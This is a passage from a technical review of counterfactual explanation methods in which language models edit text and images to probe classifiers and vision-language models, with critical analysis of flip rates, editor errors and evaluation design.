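These flip rates are based on the language models' judgments, not BERT's. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues asked the language model that wrote each edit whether the original and edited texts belonged to different categories, and counted each "yes" as a flip. They argue that this should not affect their conclusions because the language models and BERT classify about equally well. On AG News, though, BERT was right 93% of the time and Llama3-8B only 72%. Llama3-8B was the least accurate of the three guides and also had the highest flip rates on AG News, at 94% to 96%. Its edits may have been effective, or it may have been too ready to count them as flips. Only running BERT on the final edits could have shown which.

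### The iFlip loop

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, let the guide try again after a failure. Their loop works as follows:

1. The guide receives the text x, the target's label y and a different label y′, and writes a first draft.
2. The target labels the draft. If the label is y′, the loop stops and returns the draft.
3. Otherwise, the guide receives the original, the failed draft and some feedback, and writes a new draft, which goes back to step 2. The experiments allow up to five such refinements.

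The feedback comes in three kinds. Confidence feedback is the target's label for the draft and the probability it gives that label. Attribution feedback lists the ten or more words that most influenced the target, as scored by one of four methods, including SHAP and LIME. For language feedback, the guide writes a critique of its own draft and then uses it to revise the draft. The prompt for the critique contains the original text and its label, the desired label and the draft, but not the target's output on the draft. The critique therefore reflects the guide's assumptions about the target, much like the first draft.

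Stopping at the first success, which Wang, Wang and Feldhus call early stopping, prevents the guide from revising drafts that already work, which often ruins them. In one SNLI example, the hypothesis has a man making designs in the dirt outside. The second draft has him cleaning a carpet indoors, and BERT gives the desired label, "contradiction". The third draft brings back the designs in the dirt, and BERT's label returns to "neutral". With the small guide OLMo2-7B and confidence feedback, removing early stopping lowered the flip rate on AG News from 78.4% to 50.7%. Since the target had already given the desired label to the better drafts, keeping them would have avoided this loss.

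The flip rate over N texts is

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ′) ≠ f(xᵢ)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they don't. This is looser than the loop's own test, which demands the particular label y′. With two labels the tests are equivalent, but with three or four the formula also counts flips to a label nobody asked for. One SNLI pair has a girl pushing a scooter over grass and the hypothesis "The girl is outside." BERT labels it neutral, and the loop asks for a contradiction. In the fourth round, the guide moves the girl indoors and BERT answers "entailment", as if being indoors implied being outside. The loop has failed, yet the formula counts a success. For someone who wants to understand BERT, this unintended flip is probably more useful than the intended one would have been.

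### When one attempt is enough

The table gives flip rates for BERT, with the similarity between the edited and original text in brackets. Similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts' meanings, and 1 means they are the same. FIZLE here is the version that prompts directly for a minimal edit, and iFlip uses language feedback.

| Guide | Film reviews, FIZLE | Film reviews, iFlip | News, FIZLE | News, iFlip |
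|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.4% (0.900) | 98.0% (0.878) | 16.4% (0.864) | 73.2% (0.536) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.4% (0.868) | 99.6% (0.895) | 41.6% (0.707) | 90.0% (0.527) |

Llama flips the label of nearly all film reviews at the first attempt, so the loop adds little. On news, both guides usually fail at the first attempt, and the loop helps a lot. A one-pass edit is in effect a prediction about how the target will respond, and the guides predict BERT's response to sentiment much better than its response to topic. Replacing "boring" with "great" changes a review for BERT as it does for a human reader, but news topics seem to work differently. One FIZLE edit turned a story about an IBM supercomputer into "IBM Claims Tennis Crown", and BERT still labelled it science/technology, though a person would probably call it sports. BERT may have been reacting to the name IBM, but someone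 would have to remove the name and query BERT again to find out.

The edits to news may also have been too small. A review's verdict is often contained in a few words, while an article's topic is spread over names, places and institutions, so a guide that follows the instruction to change little may leave too much of the old topic in place. Qwen's one-pass edits to news stayed close to the originals, with a similarity of 0.864, and rarely worked. Llama's edits changed more, with a similarity of 0.707, and worked more often. The low success rate on news could therefore come from wrong expectations about BERT, from edits that were too small, or from both.

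Nguyen and colleagues tested the guide's assumptions about labels more directly. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on film reviews with the two labels swapped, so it tended to label good reviews negative and was right on only 17% of ordinary test reviews. The prompt included a worked example with the swapped labels, from which the guide could have inferred the swap. If a guide instead uses the ordinary meaning of "negative", it will respond to a request for that label by making a bad review worse, which pushes this target towards "positive". With CGG, the three guides flipped the target's label on 16%, 28% and 38% of reviews, compared with 86%, 94% and 97% for an ordinary BERT classifier. CGV, which queries the target on several candidates, did better, at 44%, 76% and 79%.

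Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the guides rely on prior knowledge about reviews rather than on the classifier. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the two targets differ in type as well as in their labels. A logistic regression trained on the correct labels would have been a cleaner comparison.

A flip rate also depends on the target as much as on the guide. Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested Llama's FIZLE edits to SNLI premises on BERT and on RoBERTa, a close relative trained for the same task. The edits flipped BERT's label in 40.2% of cases and RoBERTa's in 75.9%. On AG News, Llama's iFlip edits, which the loop had selected because they worked on BERT, flipped the label in 90.0% of cases on BERT and 78.2% on RoBERTa. Most of these iFlip edits evidently rely on something that the two classifiers share.

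### Better guidance or more attempts?

iFlip gives the guide both feedback and extra attempts, and its ablations, in which Wang, Wang and Feldhus removed or spoiled one part of the method at a time, help to separate the two. They ran the following comparison only with OLMo2-7B, the smallest of their guides. Every row keeps the loop and early stopping. The attribution rows use SHAP, and the last column is the plain average of the other four.

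| Feedback | Film reviews | News | SNLI, premise edited | SNLI, hypothesis edited | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% | 74.8% |
| Randomly chosen words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| Least important words | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.2% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| Most important words | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% | 77.9% |
| Confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% | 80.9% |
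| Language | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% | 78.2% |

One-pass FIZLE with the same guide averages 40%. Retrying without any feedback raises the average to about 75%, and the best feedback adds only six more points. The prompts for FIZLE and iFlip differ, so the first gain doesn't come only from extra attempts. But most of iFlip's advantage over a single pass doesn't depend on telling the guide anything about the target.

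Random words do almost as well as confidence, and better on average than the guide's own critique. Perhaps any list of words prompts the guide to move away from its previous draft, which would help even if the list contained no information. The comparison of the most and least important words also suggests this. Wang, Wang and Feldhus write that the most important words "consistently" do better, with a mean gain of 1.09% and about 11% less editing. With SHAP, though, the least important words flipped more labels on three of the four tasks. The reduction in editing may be the more reliable benefit.

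These differences are too small to support strong conclusions. A rate near 75% measured on 500 texts has a standard error of about two percentage points, and sampling from the guide adds more variation. A stronger guide may also make better use of feedback. With Qwen3-32B, language feedback flipped 75.4% of SNLI pairs with edited hypotheses, compared with 56.2% for confidence feedback. There was no random-word run for Qwen, so it is hard to tell whether the content of the critique made the difference. Critiques are also slow. For OLMo2-7B on AG News, they raised the running time from 7.3 hours to 17.9.

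The news edits have higher flip rates, but at a similarity of 0.536, they often replace much of the story. In one example, a gold-mining company's appeal against a takeover becomes a worldwide debate about mining that involves the United Nations, and BERT's label changes from business to world. Of the five checks on a flip, this edit passes the one for a changed output but fails the one for minimality, so readers cannot tell which of its many changes mattered. Undoing the changes one by one would help, but it would require more queries.

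Wang, Wang and Feldhus also asked three people to rate edits of ten AG News examples. On a six-point scale for completeness, iFlip averaged 5.1, FIZLE 3.3 and CGG 2.8. The differences are large, but this is a small sample to generalize from. The rating instructions also favor plausible edits. In an invented example, a company reports lower profits "this sports quarter" and the classifier switches from business to sports. The instructions suggest a completeness score of 1 or 2 for this edit because the text is still about business. Yet the edit would be an excellent explanation of the classifier, since it would show that a single out-of-place word can determine the label.

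### From single flips to the effect of a concept

People often want to know about a concept rather than a single document. How much, for instance, does good service matter to a classifier that predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews? Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, answer such questions with edits by a guide. For a review x whose service has the value t, they define the individual effect of changing it to t′ as

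E[f(X′) | x, do(T = t′)] − f(x).

The "do" comes from causal inference and means setting the concept to a new value while keeping the other circumstances behind the review fixed. This differs from selecting reviews that happen to praise the service. We can't observe what the same diner would have written about the same restaurant if the waiter had been friendlier, so Gat and colleagues have a guide write that review, x̃, and use f(x̃) − f(x) as an estimate. Averaging this difference over many reviews gives the effect of the concept on the target.

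*UNMASK* (2026) uses a similar difference to test whether a classifier relies on a suspected shortcut, a feature that correlates with a label in the data but isn't a good reason to assign it. It counts the feature as exploited only if removing the feature lowers the average probability of that label by more than a set margin and the drop is statistically significant.

In Gat and colleagues' method, the investigator supplies a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which. The prompt names the concept to change and the confounders to hold fixed. Confounders are concepts that influence both the changed concept and the outcome. Mediators, the concepts through which the changed concept affects the outcome, need different treatment. If a noisier room makes the ambiance worse, for example, ambiance is a mediator of the effect of noise. The language model editing the text should let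 ambiance change if the investigator wants the total effect of noise, and hold it fixed if the investigator wants only the direct effect.

One of their toy reviews reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." A correct edit of the service makes the waiter friendly and keeps the rest. Suppose the guide writes "Excellent lobster and friendly waiter." instead, and so drops the praise for the decor. If x_c is the correct edit, then

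f(x̃) − f(x) = [f(x_c) − f(x)] + [f(x̃) − f(x_c)].

The first bracket is the effect of service and the second is the error from the lost decor. If the target predicts 3.0 stars for the original, 4.2 for the correct edit and 3.8 for the faulty one, the estimated effect is 0.8 stars, but the true effect is 1.2.

Unintended changes in random directions would roughly cancel over many reviews, but changes to correlated attributes tend to go in the same direction each time. Restaurants with friendly waiters often have pleasant rooms too, so a language model that edits a review to improve the service may also add praise for the room. The estimated effect of service then includes part of the effect of ambiance, however many reviews are averaged. Reber and colleagues rewrite the rewrite, which removes side effects that are the same in both directions, such as corrected typing errors. This doesn't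 remove the bias from correlated attributes, because a model that makes the waiter rude again may also delete the praise for the room.

Gat and colleagues prove that estimates from approximate counterfactuals rank concepts correctly by importance, while any method that ignores causation ranks them wrongly in some cases. The proof assumes that the target's average output on the edited texts equals its average output under a true intervention. An edit that systematically changes a second attribute breaks this equality, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

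An investigator can check whether an edit has accidentally changed any attribute on a list. Gat and colleagues train a small classifier for each concept and discard edits that change a concept meant to stay fixed, but they do this only when preparing training data for another method. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) includes such a check in its main procedure. In a toy example, the procedure changes a papaya's softness and checks that its colour has stayed the same. Neither check can catch changes to unlisted attributes. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple estimates from generated text can be substantially biased because the same words carry both the attribute under study and others. It proposes a statistical correction that adjusts for the other content.

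Gat and colleagues measured accuracy on restaurant reviews for which people had written counterfactual versions. The error is the distance between the effects computed from the guide's edit and from the human one, averaged over 24 changes of concept and five targets. ChatGPT's error was 0.32 without examples in the prompt and 0.30 with three. The small model T5, fine-tuned on human edits, did slightly better at 0.28, perhaps because it had learnt to edit the way those people did. With examples in the prompt, averaging over ten edits per review lowered ChatGPT's error only to 0.28. This measure includes every difference between the guide's edit and the human one, so it doesn't show how much of the error comes from correlated attributes.

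Gat and colleagues also tried matching, which replaces the generated edit with a real review that has the desired service and is otherwise as similar as possible to the original. Matching needs the guide only to train the model that finds the matches, which makes it up to 1,000 times faster. Matching had an error of 0.52, clearly worse than any of the guides, compared with 0.66 for a random review with the desired service.

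A later benchmark, by a team that includes two of the same researchers, ranked the methods differently. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) consider human-written counterfactuals an imperfect standard because they only approximate what a real change of the concept would have produced. They instead build a small artificial world with explicit rules for how concepts such as a job applicant's race and experience affect one another. A language model turns the concepts into a CV. To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, update the others according to the rules, and have the model write the CV again with the same template, the same persona and no randomness. The resulting text is correct by construction, at least for this artificial world. On three such datasets, the best method overall was a form of matching that used a model fine-tuned on each dataset. Gat and colleagues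 worked with restaurant reviews and used a different standard of comparison, so it remains open whether generated edits or good matches give the better estimate for real text.

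## Proposing edits to images

For images, the language model only describes an edit, such as "remove the parked car", and a separate image editor has to make it. If the target model's label changes, the cause may be the missing car or something else the editor altered. If the label stays the same, the target model may not depend on the car, or the editor may have left part of it in the image. Neither result is very informative until someone has checked the edited image.

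### How precisely editors follow instructions

Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *PaintBench*, tested 11 image editors on simple scenes of coloured shapes, where every instruction has exactly one correct result. They sort the pixels by whether they should have changed and whether the editor got them right. The score for one picture is

correctly edited / (correctly edited + incorrectly edited + wrongly altered elsewhere),

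averaged over a range of colour tolerances from exact to lenient. The best editor, Nano Banana 2, scored 17.1%, and GPT-Image-2 scored 16.3%. Removing a shape was one of the easier tasks, at 45.8% and 50.6% for these two editors. An editor that removed a shape perfectly but visibly altered an equal number of pixels elsewhere would score 50%.

This standard is harsh, and people would probably accept many of the pictures that fail it. But the target receives pixel values, so an error that a person would overlook can still affect its output. Scores also fell when the region to edit was small or the scene contained many objects, as is common in photographs.

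We can count the recognisable, unrequested changes that editing models make to real photographs. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six editors with instructions about hair, hats, glasses and pose. The editors made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, such as changing the hair colour when the instruction was to change the hairstyle. The count covers only 35 listed categories, so it excludes any changes to the background or lighting.

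Nair and colleagues think these errors reflect correlations that the editors learned in training. If so, the errors won't average out over many photographs, just as they don't when a language model improves both the waiter and the decor in a restaurant review. The image errors were also more frequent for men, especially dark-skinned men, and for old people. If an auditor edited hairstyles to test whether a face classifier depends on them, the classifier could appear to react more strongly to the hairstyles of dark-skinned men only because the editor changed more in their pictures.

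### A search without a language model

Some methods need no guide, such as TIME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) introduced in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*. TIME uses only the target's inputs and outputs. It edits images with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that produces a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step, following a text prompt. TIME first learns a few artificial "words", numerical vectors that replace ordinary words in the prompt. One set represents the general look of the training images. For each class, TIME learns another set from the images that the target assigned to that class, so these vectors contain some information about the target.

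To explain why the target labelled a traffic scene "stop", TIME partly turns the picture back into noise using the prompt for "stop", then removes the noise using the prompt for "move". If the label doesn't flip, TIME tries again with stronger settings, which flip more labels but change more of the picture. In one test on smiling faces, increasing the noise steps from 25 to 35 raised the flip rate from 41.0% to 92.9% but lowered the similarity between the original and edited faces from 0.86 to 0.67.

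The traffic scenes come from BDD100K, a collection of images recorded from cars. The target classifier was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. TIME flipped 81.8% of the classifier's labels but changed most of the scene. Nobody can read the learned vectors, so a person has to compare the original and edited images and guess which difference mattered. In one pair that Jeanneret and colleagues discuss, the label went from "stop" to "move" after the red lights disappeared and motion blur appeared. A guide with its change named in advance at least gives the investigator a specific hypothesis to test.

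### V-CECE: edits from a list of objects

Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *V-CECE*, used the same traffic scenes and the same kind of network, but made every edit the addition, removal or replacement of a named object. For a picture that the target labels "stop", the procedure is:

1. Find the most similar picture that the target labels "move", judging similarity by the lists of objects that people have annotated in the two pictures.
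2. Work out the cheapest way to turn the first list into the second.
3. Choose one of these edits.
4. Have the editor carry it out.
5. Query the target. If the label is now "move", stop. Otherwise return to step 3.

The costs in step 2 come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy by meaning. The cost of replacing one object with another is the number of links between them in the database, and the cost of adding or deleting an object is its distance from the top of the hierarchy. Suppose the "stop" picture contains a car and a pedestrian, and the "move" picture contains only a tree. To turn the first set of objects into the second, one could replace the car with the tree and delete the pedestrian, replace the pedestrian with the tree and delete the car, or delete both and add the tree. A standard matching algorithm finds the option with the lowest total cost without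 trying them all, which matters for scenes with dozens of objects.

In the "local" variant, the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chooses the next edit in step 3 based on the current picture. In every variant, it also specifies for the editor what should appear behind an object being removed, or where a new object should go. Two other models then find and outline the region, and an old version of Stable Diffusion (1.5) repaints it.

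#### What the guarantee covers

Spanos and colleagues call the complete list of edits provably minimal and say that applying all of them is guaranteed to change the label. They argue that the edited picture would contain the same objects as a real picture that the target has already labelled "move".

But the target never receives the list of objects. Two pictures with the same objects can differ in the distance to the car ahead, the weather or the colour of the traffic lights, and an edited picture also contains any marks the editor left. The guarantee would extend to the edited picture only if the target's label depended on the list alone and the editor painted every object convincingly. "Minimal" refers to distances in WordNet, which have no connection to how much each object affects the target's label.

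The results confirm that the guarantee doesn't carry over. The procedure continues until the label flips or no edits remain. For DenseNet, the label never flipped for 11% to 15% of pictures, depending on the order of the edits.

#### What the guide adds

The "global" variant replaces the guide's choices with a fixed ranking, based on how often the matching step proposes each edit across all pictures of the class. It may use edits that are not on a given picture's list. The "local-global" variant uses only the edits on the picture's own list, in the order of the global ranking. It draws on the same edits as the local variant, so comparing the two isolates the guide's choice of order. The table gives the share of labels flipped, with the average number of edits in brackets.

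| Target | Guide's order (local) | Global ranking, same edits (local-global) | Global ranking, any edits (global) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 88.9% (4.77) | 84.8% (5.23) | 85.8% (5.37) |
| ConvNeXt | 95.4% (4.91) | 82.1% (5.81) | 81.4% (5.86) |
| EfficientNet | 98.1% (3.76) | 93.0% (4.01) | 87.8% (4.10) |
| Swin | 94.1% (4.71) | 82.6% (5.35) | 83.8% (5.30) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.1% (3.19) | 95.2% (3.21) | 95.6% (3.13) |
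| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.6% (3.10) | 98.1% (2.44) | 97.8% (2.65) |

With the same edits, the guide's order flips the four conventional classifiers' labels 4 to 13 percentage points more often than the ranking does, and it needs slightly fewer edits. The order makes no difference for Claude 3 Haiku. The guide's order does slightly worse than the ranking for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is both the guide and the target in this case.

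The prompt may explain this odd pattern. The guide is given the picture and the lists of objects to add and remove, and is prompted for "the most logical edit", but the prompt doesn't mention the target's label or the desired label. The guide is therefore not predicting which edit will change the target's label. It may help mainly by avoiding clumsy sequences, such as putting a blanket on a couch that has to be removed later. This would matter more for targets that need many edits, but it's only a guess. V-CECE doesn't include a run with the edits in random order, which would have shown how much either ordering contributes.

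#### Do convolutional networks lack human concepts?

The conventional networks needed more edits than the Claude models before they changed their labels. Spanos and colleagues conclude that the Claude models understand scenes in roughly the way people do, while the conventional networks don't. They support this with a survey in which 31 people looked at sequences of edited pictures and marked the point at which "stop" should become "move". In the DenseNet sequences, people marked the change after 2.2 edits on average, and the network changed its label after 5.2. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet sequences, people marked it after 1.3 edits on average, and the model changed its label after 2.2. In one scene, the first edit removed the car blocking the road. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its label at once, but DenseNet did so only after six edits, which had also removed the pavement and a building and added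 a strange halo.

This is suggestive, but damage from the editor could produce the same pattern. When the editor removes a large car, it may leave a smear on the road that DenseNet still treats as an obstacle and Claude does not. The remaining edits then damage the picture further, until the label changes for reasons that have little to do with any object. In that case the experiment would mostly have measured a difference in the models' robustness to bad editing, not in their concepts. A control edit that repaints the same region with a similar car in it could separate the two explanations.

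Survey respondents also judged whether the pictures were free of severe artefacts. In their table, Spanos and colleagues give 59.7% as the share of DenseNet pictures that are visually correct, but in their text they give it as the share that are visually incorrect. The table is probably right, because the appendix also puts the correct share at around 60%. If so, about 40% of the DenseNet pictures had visible faults, compared with 19% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ConvNeXt and EfficientNet did worse, with faults in 66% and 70%.

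Another concern is that the guide, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decides what to paint behind a removed object, and three of the targets in the full experiment were other Claude models. Pictures that make sense to one Claude model may well make sense to another. The guide's choice of order can't account for the result, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers flipped just as often when the global ranking set the order. But every variant used the guide's advice on what to paint, so ruling out an effect of the shared developer would require a vision-language model from another developer, as guide or as target. The Claude models also received a prompt telling them to decide whether the car has to stop or move "based on its surroundings" and to pay attention to the meaning of each class, while DenseNet had only its training labels.

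DenseNet may also depend on something that people would recognise but V-CECE cannot change. In the TIME experiment, the label changed to "move" when the red lights disappeared, and Jeanneret and colleagues observed that ACE, a method that uses the target's gradients, mostly made small changes such as altering the lights. V-CECE adds, removes and swaps objects, so it can't turn a red light green unless the annotations distinguish the two. A network that stopped at red lights would then seem to lack human concepts because V-CECE never tested the relevant one.

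Two of the paper's results also count against a general claim about convolutional networks. On Visual Genome, a collection of everyday scenes, the convolutional network ResNet18 changed its label after about 2.5 edits, slightly fewer than the 2.7 to 3.0 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed, and its flip rates were similar. Spanos and colleagues also argue that the edits that flip conventional networks are less consistent, because no single object stands out. But by their measure, the most important object scored 0.23 for both DenseNet and Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results support the narrower conclusion that this DenseNet, on these traffic scenes and with this editor, often fails to respond when an object that people consider decisive is removed.

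### UNBOX: describing what a class responds to

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) examines what a target model responds to across a whole class, rather than why it gave one image a particular label. The method starts without any photographs. A language model writes a prompt, a text-to-image model generates an image from it, and the target returns a probability for the class. The language model isn't given the class name and has to find a description that scores highly.

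Let sₜ be the target's probability for the class at step t. UNBOX computes two numbers from it:

trend = sₜ − (running average of earlier scores)

intensity = max(0, τ − sₜ)

τ is a threshold, set to 0.01 in the main experiments. A lookup table turns the two numbers into a short instruction. Suppose the average so far is 0.0003 and the new prompt scores 0.0008. The new score is higher but still very low, so the instruction reports an improvement and recommends large changes to the subject and setting. One language-model agent turns this instruction into a critique of the prompt, and a second agent uses the critique to rewrite the prompt in at most 20 words. As in the feedback loops for text, the guide gets some information about the target at every step.

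UNBOX also keeps a memory. When a prompt scores well, UNBOX splits it into words, generates an image from each meaningful word and runs the target model on that image. The five best-scoring words become the description of the class. The search ends when the target assigns ten images in a row to the class, or after 1,000 steps. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a full 1,000-step search takes around four hours for one class.

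#### Recovering the name of a class

The main test compares the five words with the true name of the class, for 30 classes from the image collection ImageNet. UNBOX scored 0.64 on ResNet50, a convolutional network, and 0.49 on ViT, a vision transformer. CLIPDissect, the best rival on ResNet50, had access to the network's weights and a set of images. It scored 0.77 on ResNet50 and 0.27 on ViT. Carnemolla and colleagues describe the score both as a similarity and as an accuracy. Random words scored 0.03, about one in 30, so the score may be the share of classes for which the words came closest to the right name.

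These are good results for a method that sees only one probability at a time. But a simpler search without a guide might also do well: generate a picture of each of a few thousand common nouns, query the target on each picture, and keep the nouns with the highest scores. UNBOX's comparisons don't include this search, so they don't show how much the two agents contribute.

Even a perfect score would show little about which features the target uses. For example, a classifier might assign every picture of clear blue water to the class "snorkel". The prompt "a snorkel" would score highly, because image generators tend to show snorkels in the sea. The search would recover the word "snorkel" and pass the test, even though the classifier doesn't depend on snorkels at all. If the search returned "water" and "waves" instead, it would describe the classifier correctly but score lower on the test.

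Something like this seems to happen. For ResNet50's snorkel class, UNBOX found that water, waves and marine animals often produced high scores without the snorkel. For ViT's "space bar" class, general scenes of typing were enough, whether or not the key was visible. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that low scores on their test may reflect a bias in the target rather than a failure of the method, but the test can't distinguish between the two. Further queries could, for example with images of a snorkel on a kitchen table and of an empty sea. The search doesn't require such pairs, and it stops once it finds a sufficient description, without checking which parts were necessary.

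Searching in words also limits what UNBOX can find. It failed on the howler monkey class, where the target model apparently relied on textures of dense foliage that are hard to describe. Small changes to the prompt hardly affected the score, so the agents had no signal to guide their search.

#### The Waterbirds result

Waterbirds is a dataset for studying misleading backgrounds. It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. A classifier trained on it tends to use the background and does badly on the exceptions. The usual measure is accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

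For this task, the search started from "a picture of a bird". Whenever a generated picture scored highly, a vision-language model listed what it showed, and UNBOX counted the most frequent terms. These included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues used such terms to separate training images that fit the misleading pattern from those that didn't, then trained a new classifier to do well on both groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 89.9% for the same procedure with the true groups.

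The 88.6% figure is for the retrained classifier, so it doesn't measure how well UNBOX explained the original one. Retraining also required the training images, although the search for terms did not. The improvement does show that the terms were useful for finding the problem cases.

It is harder to tell whether the words came from the target classifier. An image generator prompted for a duck usually adds some water, so "water" could top the list even if the classifier used only the bird. On Waterbirds, we know the background matters, so "water" is a correct answer, but on a new dataset we wouldn't know. Running the same search on a classifier trained without the misleading backgrounds would show whether "water" still appears.

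### EDCT: editing what the target claims to have used

When the target is a vision-language model, its explanations of its own answers suggest what to edit. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) uses this idea in a procedure called EDCT. The target answers a question about a picture and explains its answer. A language model extracts the visual features that the explanation cites and writes an instruction for changing each one. The editor makes the change, and the target answers and explains again.

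In one case, the target identified a sport as rugby and cited the oval ball. After the editor replaced the ball with a round football, the target still answered "rugby" and cited an oval ball, so the ball's shape in the edited picture did not produce that explanation. The target may have misperceived the ball, or it may have relied on the rest of the scene and supplied a typical reason for its answer, but the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

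The first version assumed that changing a feature the explanation presents as decisive must change the output in a predictable way. This is too strict when a picture contains several good reasons for the same answer. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car recognisable by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. If the headlights are removed, "car" is still the right answer, but the explanation should no longer mention headlights. A language-model judge now gives one point if the new answer fits the edited picture and one if the new explanation does. The score is the product of the two, so an edit counts as a success only if both fit.

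#### Checking that the edit stayed in place

The 2026 version also checks each edit before scoring the target's response:

1. A language model reads the instruction and identifies the object and the type of edit.
2. Two vision models find the object and outline it. They use the edited picture if the instruction was to add something, since the object isn't in the original, and the original picture otherwise. The outline is then widened a little to give a region M.
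3. The program aligns the two pictures, so that a slight shift of the whole scene doesn't count as a change everywhere.
4. It marks a pixel as changed if its colour or the local structure around it differs by more than a set amount.
5. It computes the share of changed pixels inside M and the share outside, and accepts the edit if

inside > 10% and outside < 30%.

If an edit fails, the editor gets one more attempt, which rescues about 20% of the failures. The rest don't count towards the score.

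The limits are generous. In a picture of a million pixels where M covers 5%, the edit has to change just over 5,000 pixels inside M and may change almost 285,000 outside it, 57 times as many. Changes too faint to pass the limit in step 4 don't count, although a model might respond to them. The check also tests only where the picture changed, so the edit could have passed if the editor had painted the rugby ball green instead of making it round.

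Ding and colleagues compared the check's results with the judgements of two people on 128 edits. The check agreed with one person on 90% of the edits and with the other on 95%, while the two people agreed with each other on 87%. These figures are encouraging, but they depend on how many of the edits were bad. If the people accepted nearly all of them, a check that accepted every edit would also agree with them most of the time.

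V-CECE repaints only a masked region and a narrow margin around it, so its edits are local by design, but many of its pictures still had visible faults. A check limited to the area outside the region would miss faults inside it, such as a smear where a car used to be.

#### What EDCT found

The 2026 test set has 300 pictures with questions covering general knowledge, driving scenes and spatial relations. Of six targets, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at 0.60 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.65), and the others ranged from 0.44 to 0.57. Spatial questions were the hardest for every target, with scores from 0.22 to 0.43. Answers usually adapted to the edit better than explanations did. For Gemma3-27B, 62% of answers fitted the picture after the first edit, but only 46% of explanations did, so the model sometimes gave a correct new answer and supported it with something that was no longer in the picture.

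Mistakes by the image editor could affect these results. The judge receives the instruction and the target's responses but not the image, and its prompt says to assume that the editor carried out every instruction. If the editor had left the ball slightly oval, the judge would have marked a correct description of it as wrong. Two results reduce this concern. In the 88 cases where both human annotators accepted the edit and agreed on the target's response, the automatic score matched theirs 83 times. Replacing the editor FLUX.2 Max with Gemini 3 Pro Image changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's score only from 0.60 to 0.61.

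Changing the language model that extracts the features and judges the responses had a larger effect. Replacing Qwen3-235B with GPT-5.2, while keeping the same Gemini editor, lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.53. In the 2025 version, the same target scored 0.67 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in this role and 0.56 with Qwen3-235B. Because one model does both jobs, the difference could come from stricter judging or from harder edits. EDCT scores are therefore comparable only within the same setup. Ding and colleagues treat a pass only as the absence of a detected inconsistency, not as proof that the explanation describes how the target reached its answer.

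### Counting the edits that failed

How a method handles bad edits can affect its results. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, made local edits to images to study which internal parts of vision-language models respond to objects, attributes and relations. They inspected the edits by hand and discarded about 10%, because the editor had failed or had changed something outside the intended region. They then kept only the cases where the target model answered correctly for the original image and differently for the edited one. This suits their purpose of tracing where in the model the difference arises. But it would be a poor way to measure how often a feature matters, because it removes the edits that had no effect on the answer. It also favours edits that changed the answer through an artefact the inspection missed.

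*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) keeps a more complete record of failed edits. It counts an edit of a chest X-ray as valid only if the editor produced a usable image, made the requested change, changed nothing else of note and left no structural faults or artefacts. Two readers judged 240 requests without knowing which method had made each image. Failed requests stay in the total, each recorded under the first condition it failed. The paper warns that meeting these conditions doesn't establish "physiological counterfactual validity". A convincing X-ray without a given abnormality may not match what that patient's X-ray would have looked like in good health.

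Keeping the failures in the total also shows how much they could change the flip rate. Suppose a guide proposes 100 edits, 70 pass the check, and 35 of those flip the target's label. The flip rate among the valid edits is 50%, but if the editor had made the other 30 edits successfully, the rate for all 100 could have been anywhere from 35% to 65%. The failures are also unlikely to be a random sample, since editors fail most often on small regions and crowded scenes.

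## Agents that test their own hypotheses about a model's behaviour

The methods for text and images mostly start from a label and look for an edit that changes it. With a chatbot, people more often want to know why it did something odd, and a long prompt may contain dozens of possible causes. An agent (a language model that can call tools and act on the results) can propose several causes, then design and run an experiment to test each one.

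A case from Karvonen and colleagues shows the difference between proposing causes of a model's behaviour, predicting which ones matter, and testing them. A prompt asked the language model Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning gave the show's fame as the reason. Possible causes are easy to propose, since the show is famous, suits a story, and came first in the list. Predicting which of these matters is harder, because nothing in the reasoning suggests that the show's position had an effect. A single experiment showed that it did. With the show moved to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

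### The four steps of CHIVE

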